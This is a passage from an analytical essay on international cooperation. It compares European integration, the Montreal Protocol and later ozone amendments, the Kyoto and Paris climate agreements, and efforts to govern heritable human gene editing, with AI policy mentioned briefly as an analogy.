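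His criticism is less effective against the version that Dieter Grimm published in 1995, in an article on whether Europe needed a constitution. Grimm, a judge in the other half of the same court, had not taken part in the Maastricht decision. He did not require common descent, but worried that Europeans had no shared newspapers, broadcasters or parties through which to argue with one another, and that their many languages made these hard to create. *Portrait of a union* (2020) quotes his remark that European politics "lacks a matching public".

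Suppose the European Parliament could cut pensions. A retired teacher in Portugal and a young nurse in Finland would follow the debate in different newspapers and vote for different parties. Neither would be likely to hear the other's case, and if the cut passed, the teacher would have little reason to see it as a decision of her own community. Grimm feared that a constitution would make the EU look like a democratic state while it still lacked a public that debated issues together, and would weaken the national parliaments, which had such publics.

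The court and Grimm both made a claim about legitimacy. They did not deny that states without a common people could adopt and comply with European law, since the member states had been doing so for forty years.

### Habermas and the constitution as a catalyst

Jürgen Habermas answered Grimm in 1995 and developed his answer in a later essay. According to Hwang's *Konstitutionalisierung jenseits der Demokratie?*, Habermas thought Europe could have both democracy and a constitution without a people that existed before politics.

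In *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, Habermas argues mainly from the history of nations. People who once identified with a village or a ruling family came to feel part of a nation as they read newspapers, voted, served in armies and learned national history. Democracy and national feeling strengthened each other, so neither simply came first. This process taught people to accept duties to millions of strangers, which he calls "solidarity among strangers". He sees no reason why the process must stop at national borders.

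He said that for the process to continue, Europe would need organisations active across borders, a common public debate, and a political culture that all citizens can share. He thought a constitution could speed up all three. This would begin with a referendum, and the campaign would give people across Europe a reason to discuss the same question at the same time. Once the European Parliament had more visible powers, parties, unions and protesters would focus more of their effort on it.

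Habermas thought national media could carry the common debate, without a common newspaper or language, if they reported the same controversies and one another's arguments, as they already did for a few days around meetings of European leaders. The Portuguese teacher could then read the Finnish nurse's case in Portuguese.

Habermas and Grimm agreed that democracy needs a public debate, but disagreed about whether a constitution should wait for it. The historical argument shows that a wider solidarity is possible, but not that a constitution would produce it. National governments also had compulsory schools, conscription and sometimes war to bind their citizens together, and the EU has none of these. Habermas doubted that Schuman's economic method was enough, because he thought that expectations of economic gain could hardly win support for a political union.

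Elections to the European Parliament offer a partial test of whether giving a shared institution more power brings more voters. Governments gave the Parliament more power in nearly every major treaty after the first direct election in 1979, but turnout fell from 62 per cent in that election to 43 per cent in 2014, then recovered to about 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024. Part of the fall came from the entry of countries where few people vote in any election.

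### Several peoples governing together

The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis rejects the assumption, shared by Grimm and Habermas, that a full democracy requires one public. In *The Idea of European Demoicracy* (2013), she concedes that the court was right that there is no European people, and then asks, "but so what?" Her word "demoicracy" comes from *demoi*, the Greek plural for peoples. In *Political Union* (2014), she defines it as a union of peoples "who govern together but not as one".

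In a demoicracy, national parliaments remain central, but each people opens its political system to the others and recognises theirs as equally valid. A 1979 court case shows how this can work. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept out a weaker blackcurrant liqueur from Dijon. The European Court of Justice ruled that Germany needed a good reason, such as a danger to health, to exclude a drink that was lawfully on sale in France. The Germans had to trust that French rules were good enough, but they did not have to adopt those rules or become one people with the French.

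This arrangement requires more than the accommodation view does, because governments that are merely on workable terms do not usually let foreign laws determine what their own shops can sell. Nicolaïdis admits that the arrangement may be unstable. A crisis can create pressure to merge, and the attempt can provoke people to separate.

She also doubts that her model supports a constitution for the world. She has long opposed treating global bodies such as the World Trade Organization as if they had one, and considers the idea neither plausible nor desirable. Schutze asks whether the United Nations might be a demoicracy. It is at best a very weak one, because its members do not have to recognise one another's laws as equivalent, and many do not let their own peoples govern.

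### The puzzle of founding

The dispute between Grimm and Habermas is a modern form of an older puzzle. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau wrote that people founding a state will accept good laws only if they already have a public spirit, but that people acquire this spirit by living under good laws. His solution was an exceptionally wise lawgiver who could persuade people that the laws came from the gods.

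The French philosopher Jacques Derrida found a related puzzle in the American Declaration of Independence. Its signers claimed to act in the name of "the good People of these Colonies", but Derrida pointed out that this people did not exist as an independent body until the representatives signed. Critical Legal Thinking's *Declarations of Independence* (2013) quotes his conclusion that "the signature invents the signer". The signature only recorded a fact if the Americans were already a free people, but the representatives had nobody to represent if they were not. Derrida thought the declaration depended on leaving this question undecided.

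Rousseau's puzzle is about motives, and founding an institution gradually largely solves it. In 1951 people only had to tolerate joint control of coal and steel; they did not have to feel European enough to share a currency. They could get used to one arrangement before their governments proposed another. The puzzle remains when a founding has to happen quickly, because people must accept large demands before they have any experience of the institution making them. This was the difficulty with the plans for a world government in the 1940s.

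Gradual steps also help with Derrida's puzzle about authority, because an existing body can approve each one. The parliaments of the six founding members ratified the coal and steel treaty, so nobody had to sign on behalf of a European people. The American founding was less sudden than Derrida's account suggests, because colonial assemblies and conventions had chosen the delegates to Congress, which had been meeting on and off since 1774.

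Part of the puzzle remains, however. In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009), on a later EU treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court again held that the peoples of the member states were the source of democratic authority. On its view, national parliaments can lend powers to the EU indefinitely without this ever amounting to a decision by one European people to govern itself. A union avoids the puzzle if it never claims to speak for such a people, but a European state would still have to face it, and could perhaps resolve it only if later generations came to accept the founding as their own.

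### Deutsch and the expectation of peace

In 1957 the political scientist Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues published *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area*, a study of how groups of people had stopped expecting war with one another. They called such a group a "security community". Some, like England and Scotland, had merged under one government, while others, like the United States and Canada, had kept separate governments.

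Deutsch's group studied ten historical cases from Europe and North America. They found that peace between separate governments was easier to achieve and preserve than a merger. Such peace required compatible political values, an ability to predict each other's behaviour, and governments that could respond to each other's needs quickly and without violence. A merger required all of these and much more, including many kinds of contact between ordinary people and an expectation of economic gain.

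Norway and Sweden shared a king until 1905, when Norway ended the union and both sides moved troops towards the border. They settled the dispute by negotiation, and within a few years neither expected to fight the other. Their relations became more secure after they gave up a common institution, which is a problem for the rules-first view.

The study also poses a problem for a strict accommodation view, because Deutsch's group argued that lasting peace depended on "we-feeling" as well as workable terms. By "we-feeling" they meant mutual sympathy, trust, and some identification with the other side's interests. This requires less than full political community, since Canadians can feel it towards Americans without letting Americans outvote them. But the group's idea of a sense of community also included successful prediction and cooperation, so it partly included the behaviour it was supposed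 to explain. All ten cases also came from one region of the world.

Europe passes Deutsch's test. France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945, and hardly anyone in either country now expects another. The EU's contribution to this is less certain. Norway and Switzerland never joined, and their neighbours do not expect to fight them either. Democracy, the American alliance and the memory of the Second World War would probably have kept much of western Europe at peace even without a common market.

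### The constitution and the voters

European governments tried something close to Habermas's proposal a few years after his essay. A convention of politicians drafted a constitution, and the governments signed it in October 2004. Schmitz (2004), in *A European Constitution implies a European people*, noted that lawyers such as Grimm were still debating in the 1990s whether a European constitution was possible even in theory. Grimm (2004), in the Berlin lecture *Integration durch Verfassung*, argued that a constitution was legally unnecessary because governments could make every useful reform by amending the treaties.

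Spanish voters approved the constitution in February 2005. In France, 55 per cent voted against it on 29 May, and three days later 62 per cent of Dutch voters did the same. The constitution needed the approval of every member, so it could not take effect. Governments put most of its contents into the Lisbon Treaty of 2007, an ordinary amending treaty of the kind Grimm had recommended. Only Ireland held a referendum on that treaty. Irish voters rejected it in 2008 and approved it in a second vote in 2009.

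The French campaign produced the kind of wide public argument that Habermas wanted, but much of it was about France. In a survey for the European Commission, the EU's executive, French opponents most often said they voted no because they feared for French jobs. Dutch opponents most often said that they had too little information. *Habermas, Supranational Democracy and the European Constitution* attributes the rejection partly to the constitution's supporters lacking any grand vision, but also argues that legal integration has not brought social integration.

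The rejection was an imperfect test of Habermas's idea. He had wanted a Europe-wide debate at the start, but voters got a finished text of several hundred pages, and most countries put it only to their parliaments. The result still shows a practical weakness in his argument. A referendum may help create a common public, but its voters still belong to the old national publics and can end the process by voting no.

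### Whether Europeans came to feel European

The European Commission has run the Eurobarometer opinion surveys since the 1970s. In one question, respondents choose whether they see themselves as members of their nation only, as European only, or as both. About 38 per cent chose only their nation in 1992. That share was 42 per cent in 2013, after the eurozone debt crisis, and fell to around a third by the end of the decade. Most of the others put their nation first and Europe second, and about 2 per cent have usually chosen only European.

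On a more encouraging measure, the share of respondents who felt that they were citizens of the EU rose from 62 per cent in 2010 to 73 per cent in 2019 and 75 per cent in the spring of 2025. However, nearly all respondents are legally EU citizens, so they can agree without feeling much attachment. Britain's departure in 2020 also raised the average slightly, because the British were among the least likely to feel European.

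Some common feeling has therefore grown alongside national identity, slowly and with setbacks. The sociologist Neil Fligstein found in *Euroclash* (2008) that the people who felt most European were mainly educated professionals who travelled and dealt with other Europeans at work. This partly supports the rules-first view, because common rules made such lives easier. But people who already felt European may have been more likely to choose such lives. In Britain, 43 years of membership did not create enough common feeling to prevent 52 per cent of voters from choosing to leave in 2016.

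The pandemic tested whether people would bear costs for one another, which surveys cannot show. In 2012 Chancellor Angela Merkel reportedly told her allies in parliament that Europe would not share liability for debts as long as she lived. In July 2020 she and the other leaders agreed that the EU would borrow up to €750 billion, distribute €390 billion of it as grants and lend the rest. Italy and Spain, which the virus had hit early, would receive the largest grants. The EU will use its common budget to repay the borrowing behind the grants by 2058, so richer members will pay for much of what poorer ones received.

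The borrowing showed real but modest solidarity. The Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden had first insisted on cutting the grants from €500 billion. German companies also had a strong interest in customers in Italy and Spain. The leaders presented the borrowing as a one-time response to an emergency, and all 27 members had to approve it. The EU's regular budget is only about 1 per cent of its members' income, while many of the same governments spend close to half of their national income at home.

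Governments usually accept being outvoted on ordinary EU laws. They have been less willing to accept it when the decision affected who may live in their country. In September 2015 a majority of governments voted to move 120,000 asylum seekers out of Italy and Greece and distribute them among other member states. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against. Hungary and Slovakia challenged the decision in court and lost, but Hungary still took nobody. A new Polish government also refused, although its predecessor had voted for the plan. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland in 2020, more than two years after the scheme had ended.

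### How far Europe's conditions carry over to the world

Europe's experience therefore partly supports the view that shared rules can come before a political community. Common rules came before most of the feeling of community among Europeans and probably contributed to it, but after more than seventy years Europeans only partly form a political community. European integration also had several kinds of help that the world as a whole may not have.

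EU members are near one another, and most trade more with each other than with the rest of the world. Millions of people live in a member state other than their own. Trade and travel link the world as a whole much more loosely, and few people deal regularly with distant countries.

National judges apply EU law and send difficult questions to the European Court of Justice. A government that ignores EU law may therefore have to defy its own judges, which is much harder than ignoring an international body. This check works only where judges are independent. When Poland's government brought its judges under political control after 2015, the EU spent years in dispute with it. Many of the world's governments have never allowed their judges to rule against them on important matters.

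The economies of the EU's founding members grew quickly in the 1950s and 1960s, so their governments could compensate farmers, miners and poorer regions for the costs of integration. Later the EU could require democracy and working courts of any country that wanted to join. A rule for the whole world would have to include governments that could not meet these conditions. Being selective about members also excluded people whom Europe's plans affected. The Schuman Declaration listed the development of Africa among Europe's tasks, at a time when Europeans ruled most of the continent and hardly any Africans could take part in the decision.

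American protection is the hardest condition to reproduce globally. France could let German industry recover because American troops would defend France if the plan failed, and West Germany could accept limits on its power for the same reason. A global agreement would have no outside protector. If the United States and China agreed on rules for advanced AI, for example, no stronger country could protect either from the other.

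Schuman's method does not depend on all of these conditions. A few governments can start with one industry that matters for war, apply the same rules to every party and let others join later. But France and West Germany adopted joint control of coal and steel when West Germany was disarmed and the United States was protecting both countries. The French parliament also rejected a common army two years after joint control began.

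## The ozone treaties

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the industrial chemicals that destroy this layer. Its 198 parties are every member of the United Nations, four other governments and the European Union. When western Europe began to integrate, the United States protected its countries from one another. No outside power does this for the protocol's parties, yet they have almost entirely stopped using the chemicals.

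### From Vienna to Kigali

The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and cleaning fluids. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs rise into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Several European governments, whose chemical companies exported CFCs, resisted stronger limits.

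In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which commits its parties to cooperate on research and monitoring but does not limit any chemical. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries could use more of the chemicals during a grace period before their own limits began, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). The treaty needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world use, and it entered into force in January 1989.

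China and India had not joined the Montreal Protocol. Both expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators, and they argued that rich countries had caused the ozone damage. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production altogether and set up a fund for richer countries to pay poorer countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for three years, and the parties promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

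The Protocol also has an unusual voting rule. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most of the rich countries and most of the poor ones can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers. The decision binds even the parties that voted against it. This resembles majority rule in a political community, but it applies only to a short list of chemicals, and an outvoted government may leave the treaty after giving notice. In practice the parties have decided by consensus. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

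Timor-Leste ratified the Protocol in September 2009, and every country was then a party to it. In October 2016 the parties adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment requires countries to cut HFC use by 80 to 85 per cent, the richest by 2036 and the last group by 2047. Madagascar became the 174th party to ratify it on 10 August 2026, according to IIR's *Madagascar joins global effort against climate change* (2026).

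Iran has not yet ratified the Kigali amendment. Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reports that an Iranian official blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks on his country's infrastructure. He still called for continued cooperation under the Protocol, to which the United States and Israel also belong.

### Compliance and recovery

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaties. Some producers have cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although production should have stopped worldwide in 2010. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Other countries could detect the breach from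 outside, as they can with nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

Detection is harder for some other gases. Governments report much lower emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing, than scientists find in the air. At a meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties only encouraged one another to share their measurements and couldn't agree on the terms for new monitoring stations.

Even with full compliance, the ozone layer would take decades to recover, because CFCs stay in the air for so long. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) co-sponsors an official assessment every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of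 the year (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)). The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, a news report from November 2026, puts the recovery of the Antarctic hole in the 2070s.

The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories turn into other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent of these chemicals would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that emissions from such uses are now one cause of the ozone layer's delayed recovery.

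The ozone hole's size in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the mildest in more than two decades, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the 2026 hole's size mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air there.

### Barrett's explanation

In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), the economist Scott Barrett credits the Protocol's success to credible sanctions and well-designed enforcement. On his account, the treaty is self-enforcing, so governments could join and comply with it without caring about one another.

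The largest users of CFCs had a lot to gain. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion in 1985 dollars and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The agency put the benefits to the United States at about $1.4 trillion if it made the same cuts alone. These figures depend on putting a price on deaths many decades ahead, but even if the agency had overstated the benefit of acting alone fiftyfold, the cuts would still have been worth their cost. The Reagan administration, which disliked most environmental regulation, pressed for a treaty, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to none.

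Manufacturers also expected substitutes. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A worldwide limit would create that market and bind DuPont's foreign competitors too.

The treaty also gave countries an economic reason to join. Parties may not trade CFCs with non-parties or import products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, from them. Without this ban, factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty. South Korea, which was expanding its CFC production and exported large numbers of appliances, joined in 1992. Taiwan couldn't join, because the UN does not recognise it as a state, but it followed the limits anyway to protect its exports. This is good evidence for Barrett's explanation, because Taiwan had a reason to comply even though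 it was not a party.

Finally, those who stood to lose received money. The fund created in London helped developing countries change their factories, and in the 1990s other governments paid Russia to close its remaining CFC plants after it missed its deadline. More recently, however, the parties have agreed to less than the estimated need. In November 2026 they settled on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over. The previous three-year total was $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The treaty's own expert panel had estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026).

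Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* describes a similar design in the fur seal treaty of 1911. Hunters from several countries were killing seals at sea faster than the herds could breed. The United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) agreed to ban hunting at sea, although Russia and Japan had been at war six years earlier. The United States and Russia owned the main breeding islands, so they gave Japan and Canada a share of the skins taken on land. The parties also refused to import any skins taken at sea.

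### An example with ten states

Suppose ten identical states all release a harmful gas. Each state that stops loses 6, and all ten states gain 1 each from the cleaner air. Stopping therefore leaves a state 5 worse off, whatever the others do. Yet if all ten stop, each gains 10 and loses 6, so each ends up 4 better off than if none had stopped.

Now suppose the states that stop form a treaty and refuse to trade with the others. An outsider loses 2 for each treaty member. The table shows how one state fares depending on how many of the other nine have joined.

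| Other states in the treaty | It joins | It stays out, no trade penalty | It stays out, trade penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | −3 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −6 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | −9 |

Without the penalty, staying out is always better by 5. With it, joining becomes the better choice once three other states have joined. But the first few members would still lose by joining, so all ten might wait forever.

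A minimum number of parties solves this problem. If the treaty takes effect only when seven of the ten states have ratified it, the first six lose nothing by ratifying. The seventh then chooses between no treaty, which gives it 0, and a treaty with seven members, which gives it 1. Once it joins, the other three do better by joining too, and all ten end up with 4. A minimum of six would not be enough, because each member would gain 6 and lose 6. With a minimum of seven but no trade penalty, the last three states would stay out and still enjoy the cleaner air.

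A payment can persuade a state with higher costs to join. Suppose the tenth state's cuts cost it 20 instead of 6. It then gets −10 by joining and −9 by staying out. The other nine states gain 9 in total from its cuts, so they can give it 2 and still benefit, which raises its result from joining to −8.

The example assumes that everyone knows these numbers, that members comply after joining and stop trading with outsiders, and that the trade ban does not hurt members. If a member loses 2 for every outsider it stops trading with, joining becomes the better choice only once six others have joined, and members gain from the treaty only if there are at least nine of them. Members might then be tempted to ignore the ban. The ozone ban was more credible because it covered few goods and protected companies that had already switched to substitutes. Some proposals for limits on advanced AI include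 similar incentives.

The United States was also in a better position than any of the ten states, because its government estimated that it would gain from making cuts even if no other country made them.

### Kyoto and Paris

Climate change looks like a similar problem. Greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting chemicals both stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and no country can solve either problem alone (Sunstein 2007). Mostly the same governments have negotiated over both, but they have had much less success on the climate.

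The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the cuts would be worth their cost to the world as a whole if countries made them cheaply, but warned that the treaty might not achieve them. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer were more pessimistic, especially about the United States. They estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Later research generally puts the damage from climate change higher, but American politicians at the time saw large costs at home and most of the benefits abroad. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without limiting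 those of developing countries, and the United States never ratified Kyoto.

Kyoto needed a minimum number of parties to take effect, and it entered into force in 2005 without the United States. It had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out. A country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could negotiate its next limit or leave. Canada left in 2012, when it was far above its limit, and faced no penalty. World emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Barrett (2002) argued that Kyoto's basic problem was its national limits, which someone would have to enforce. He suggested that governments jointly fund research and agree on technical standards, since countries would have their own reasons to take part.

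Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The agreement may still have helped. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the November 2026 climate talks, notes that some projections before Paris put warming above 4°C, while current national plans would lead to about 2.6°C if governments carried them out in full. Much cheaper solar and wind power also contributed to the drop in projected warming.

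Governments never adopted the draft. The talks in Antalya ended on 22 November without an overall deal because countries disagreed about fossil fuels, although they agreed on 36 other items (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* (2026)). Two weeks earlier, largely the same governments had adopted 22 decisions on ozone in Kigali. Their sense of common membership can hardly have changed in that time, so it does not explain why they have done so much better on ozone than on climate.

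A defender of the community-first view could reply that climate treaties require more of states. Magraw (2008), who criticised Sunstein's comparison, stressed that climate change has a much broader range of causes than ozone depletion and requires many more government measures. A few companies made most CFCs, whereas nearly everyone burns coal, oil or gas. States may therefore need much more community to accept an expensive rule than a cheap one. Comparing the ozone and climate treaties can't rule this out, because they differ in both cost and enforcement.

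### Scientists and a shared danger

Another reply is that the ozone negotiators did have a community, though a small one. The political scientist Peter Haas argued in 1992 that atmospheric scientists and officials in several countries shared an understanding of the problem and persuaded their governments to act. The WMO's secretary-general, Celeste Saulo, credits the treaty's success partly to "trust, international collaboration and commitment to free data exchange" (Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025)). Many ordinary people felt threatened too, and American sales of CFC spray cans fell steeply in the mid-1970s, before the government banned them.

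Without the scientists, nobody would have known that CFCs were dangerous. But they mainly changed what governments knew about their own interests, and had no power to make a government accept a vote or pay for another country's refrigerators. Climate scientists have had a larger network since 1988, when governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and people around the world have heard its warnings. If a scientific network and a shared sense of danger were enough, the Kyoto Protocol should have done much better.

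The ozone treaties may have built some trust among the officials who work on them. By 2016 these officials had decades of experience with the fund and the trade rules, which made it easier to take on HFCs in Kigali than in the climate talks. This fits Mitrany's idea that governments can move from one practical task to a larger one. But so far cooperation has spread only from one group of industrial gases to another. Governments have not extended the trade ban to coal or oil.

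## Human gene editing and the demand for broad societal consensus

Gene editing changes the DNA of living cells at a chosen point. Editing an embryo is called heritable because the resulting child carries the change throughout the body and can pass it on to descendants.

Scientists made broad public agreement a condition for using heritable gene editing, whereas no government asked whether the world's public agreed before it limited CFCs. In December 2015, three years after researchers introduced the editing tool CRISPR, the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. According to the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the organisers concluded that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the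 proposed application".

Restraint is the starting point for heritable gene editing, and people have to agree before anyone may go ahead, whereas rivals had to agree before anything could restrain them from using the atomic bomb. Campaigners who want to halt the development of superintelligence now similarly ask for public support before it can go ahead.

### Whose consensus, and how to observe it

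The organisers did not say which society had to agree. They wrote that each nation has the authority to regulate what happens on its territory, which suggests a national consensus. They also wrote that "the human genome is shared among all nations" and that altered genes would not stay within one country, which suggests a global one. If most people in Britain came to accept editing embryos to prevent sickle cell disease but most people in Brazil did not, a London clinic could open under the national standard but would have to wait under the global one.

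The twelve organisers were a narrow group. Six worked in the United States, two each in Britain and China, and one each in Canada and Germany. Ten were scientists or physicians. The organisers asked the academies to create a continuing forum that would include people with disabilities, faith leaders and members of the public, and the academies' presidents welcomed the idea (Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015)). The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* pointed out that the summit was not designed to produce consensus even among its participants.

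Whether opinion polls show a consensus on gene editing depends heavily on the question. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found that majorities in all 20 countries it surveyed favoured editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In the same survey, majorities in 16 of those countries called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology, as Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) reports. Respondents who approved of treating "serious disease" may also have had different diseases in mind. A Dutch group that reviewed ten years of such studies found that participants were mostly white and highly educated.

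The philosopher Françoise Baylis, one of the twelve organisers, argues in *Altered Inheritance* (2019) that consensus does not require unanimity and can include people who still disagree but have had a fair hearing and are willing to live with the result. This willingness resembles one trait of a political community, whose members accept decisions after losing the argument. If the consensus has to be global, meeting her standard would require more of humanity than any treaty on nuclear weapons or the ozone layer did.

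A national parliament can settle such questions without consensus. In February 2015 British MPs voted by 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation, a technique that replaces a small set of faulty genes outside the cell's nucleus and can make a heritable change. The Church of England and the Catholic Church had raised objections. The vote followed years of public consultation, and opponents accepted that it was now the law. The world has no comparable body to make this decision.

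### What governments had agreed before 2015

The oldest binding rule is in a treaty on human rights and biomedicine that the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Its preamble begins by citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 (Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (1997)). Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention permits changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants.

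By November 2025, 31 states had ratified the Oviedo Convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine had signed but not ratified it. Britain, Germany and Russia never signed, and neither did the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia or Mexico, which were all eligible. The British government thought the treaty too strict on embryo research, and many Germans thought it gave too little protection to research subjects who cannot consent. But both countries' own laws ban heritable editing, as Article 13 of the treaty does.

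UNESCO's member states adopted a declaration on the human genome by acclamation in November 1997, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it a year later. Its first article describes the genome as underlying the unity of the human family and, "in a symbolic sense", as the heritage of humanity. The word "symbolic" matters because international lawyers also call the deep seabed a common heritage, where the phrase limits what states may claim and exploit. UNESCO's declaration gives humanity no such control over the genome. It rejects cloning to produce babies, but mentions heritable editing only as a practice that could be contrary to human dignity.

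The UN then tried to turn widespread opposition to reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a baby, into a treaty. France and Germany proposed a ban in 2001, but the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to cover therapeutic cloning too, in which researchers clone an embryo to obtain stem cells. In November 2004 the General Assembly's legal committee gave up on a treaty and turned to a declaration, which it approved the following February by 71 votes to 35, with 43 abstentions (United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005)).

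The full Assembly adopted the declaration in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 members absent, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted for it. The UN lists Russia and Libya as absent, though their delegates said they had voted in favour. Nigeria, Kyrgyzstan and Antigua and Barbuda said they would have voted yes had they been present. Adding all five would bring the total to 89, still fewer than half.

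Hardly anyone in the debate defended cloning babies, and Singapore's delegate said states still unanimously wanted to ban it. States disagreed over the declaration's call to protect "human life", which might include embryos in a laboratory. Britain voted against the declaration because this wording was ambiguous. South Africa abstained, and its delegate thought the ambiguity was meant to let countries continue their research. Many Islamic states also abstained, reportedly because they had no agreed view on stem cell research (Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non binding human cloning ban*). Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted no because the declaration lacked consensus.

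Vague wording had helped governments vote together in 1948. It failed to do so in 2005, partly because British, Chinese and other laboratories were already doing research that the wording might cover, and because supporters such as Nigeria openly called the declaration a step towards a total ban. The states agreed about reproductive cloning and could probably have banned it by treaty, but no treaty was adopted because some of them would accept only a ban on all cloning.

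### He Jiankui

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to make the girls resistant to it. Many people asked what medical need could justify this (Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025)), since clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. A third edited child was born the next year.

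Chinese guidelines had forbidden such pregnancies since 2003 but set no clear criminal penalty. Investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval. Several American scientists had known about his plans but had not made them public. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in itself, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

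In this case, a norm among scientists failed to restrain someone determined to break it when nobody was inspecting laboratories. More public agreement would hardly have helped, because He Jiankui already knew that most of his colleagues would object and worked in secret for that reason.

Scientists upheld the norm better afterwards. More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature and he did not go ahead. No other scientist has publicly claimed the birth of an edited child. He Jiankui's punishment and the poor state of the technology probably deterred some people. Early versions of CRISPR often made large unintended changes in embryos, and sometimes destroyed a whole chromosome.

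### The call for a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Four of them, including Baylis and the geneticist Eric Lander, had helped to organise the 2015 summit. They did not ask for a treaty. Governments would each promise to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country that wanted to permit a particular use would have to do three things:

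1. announce its plan and discuss it with other countries for about two years;
2. show through an open evaluation that the use was justified;
3. establish that its own society broadly agreed.

This meant that the consensus had to be national. The signatories added that consensus meant neither unanimity nor a simple majority, and left national authorities to judge whether it existed. That is workable, but a government that wants to attract clinics could declare a consensus without good evidence of one. Other countries could object during the two years of discussion but could not stop that government from going ahead.

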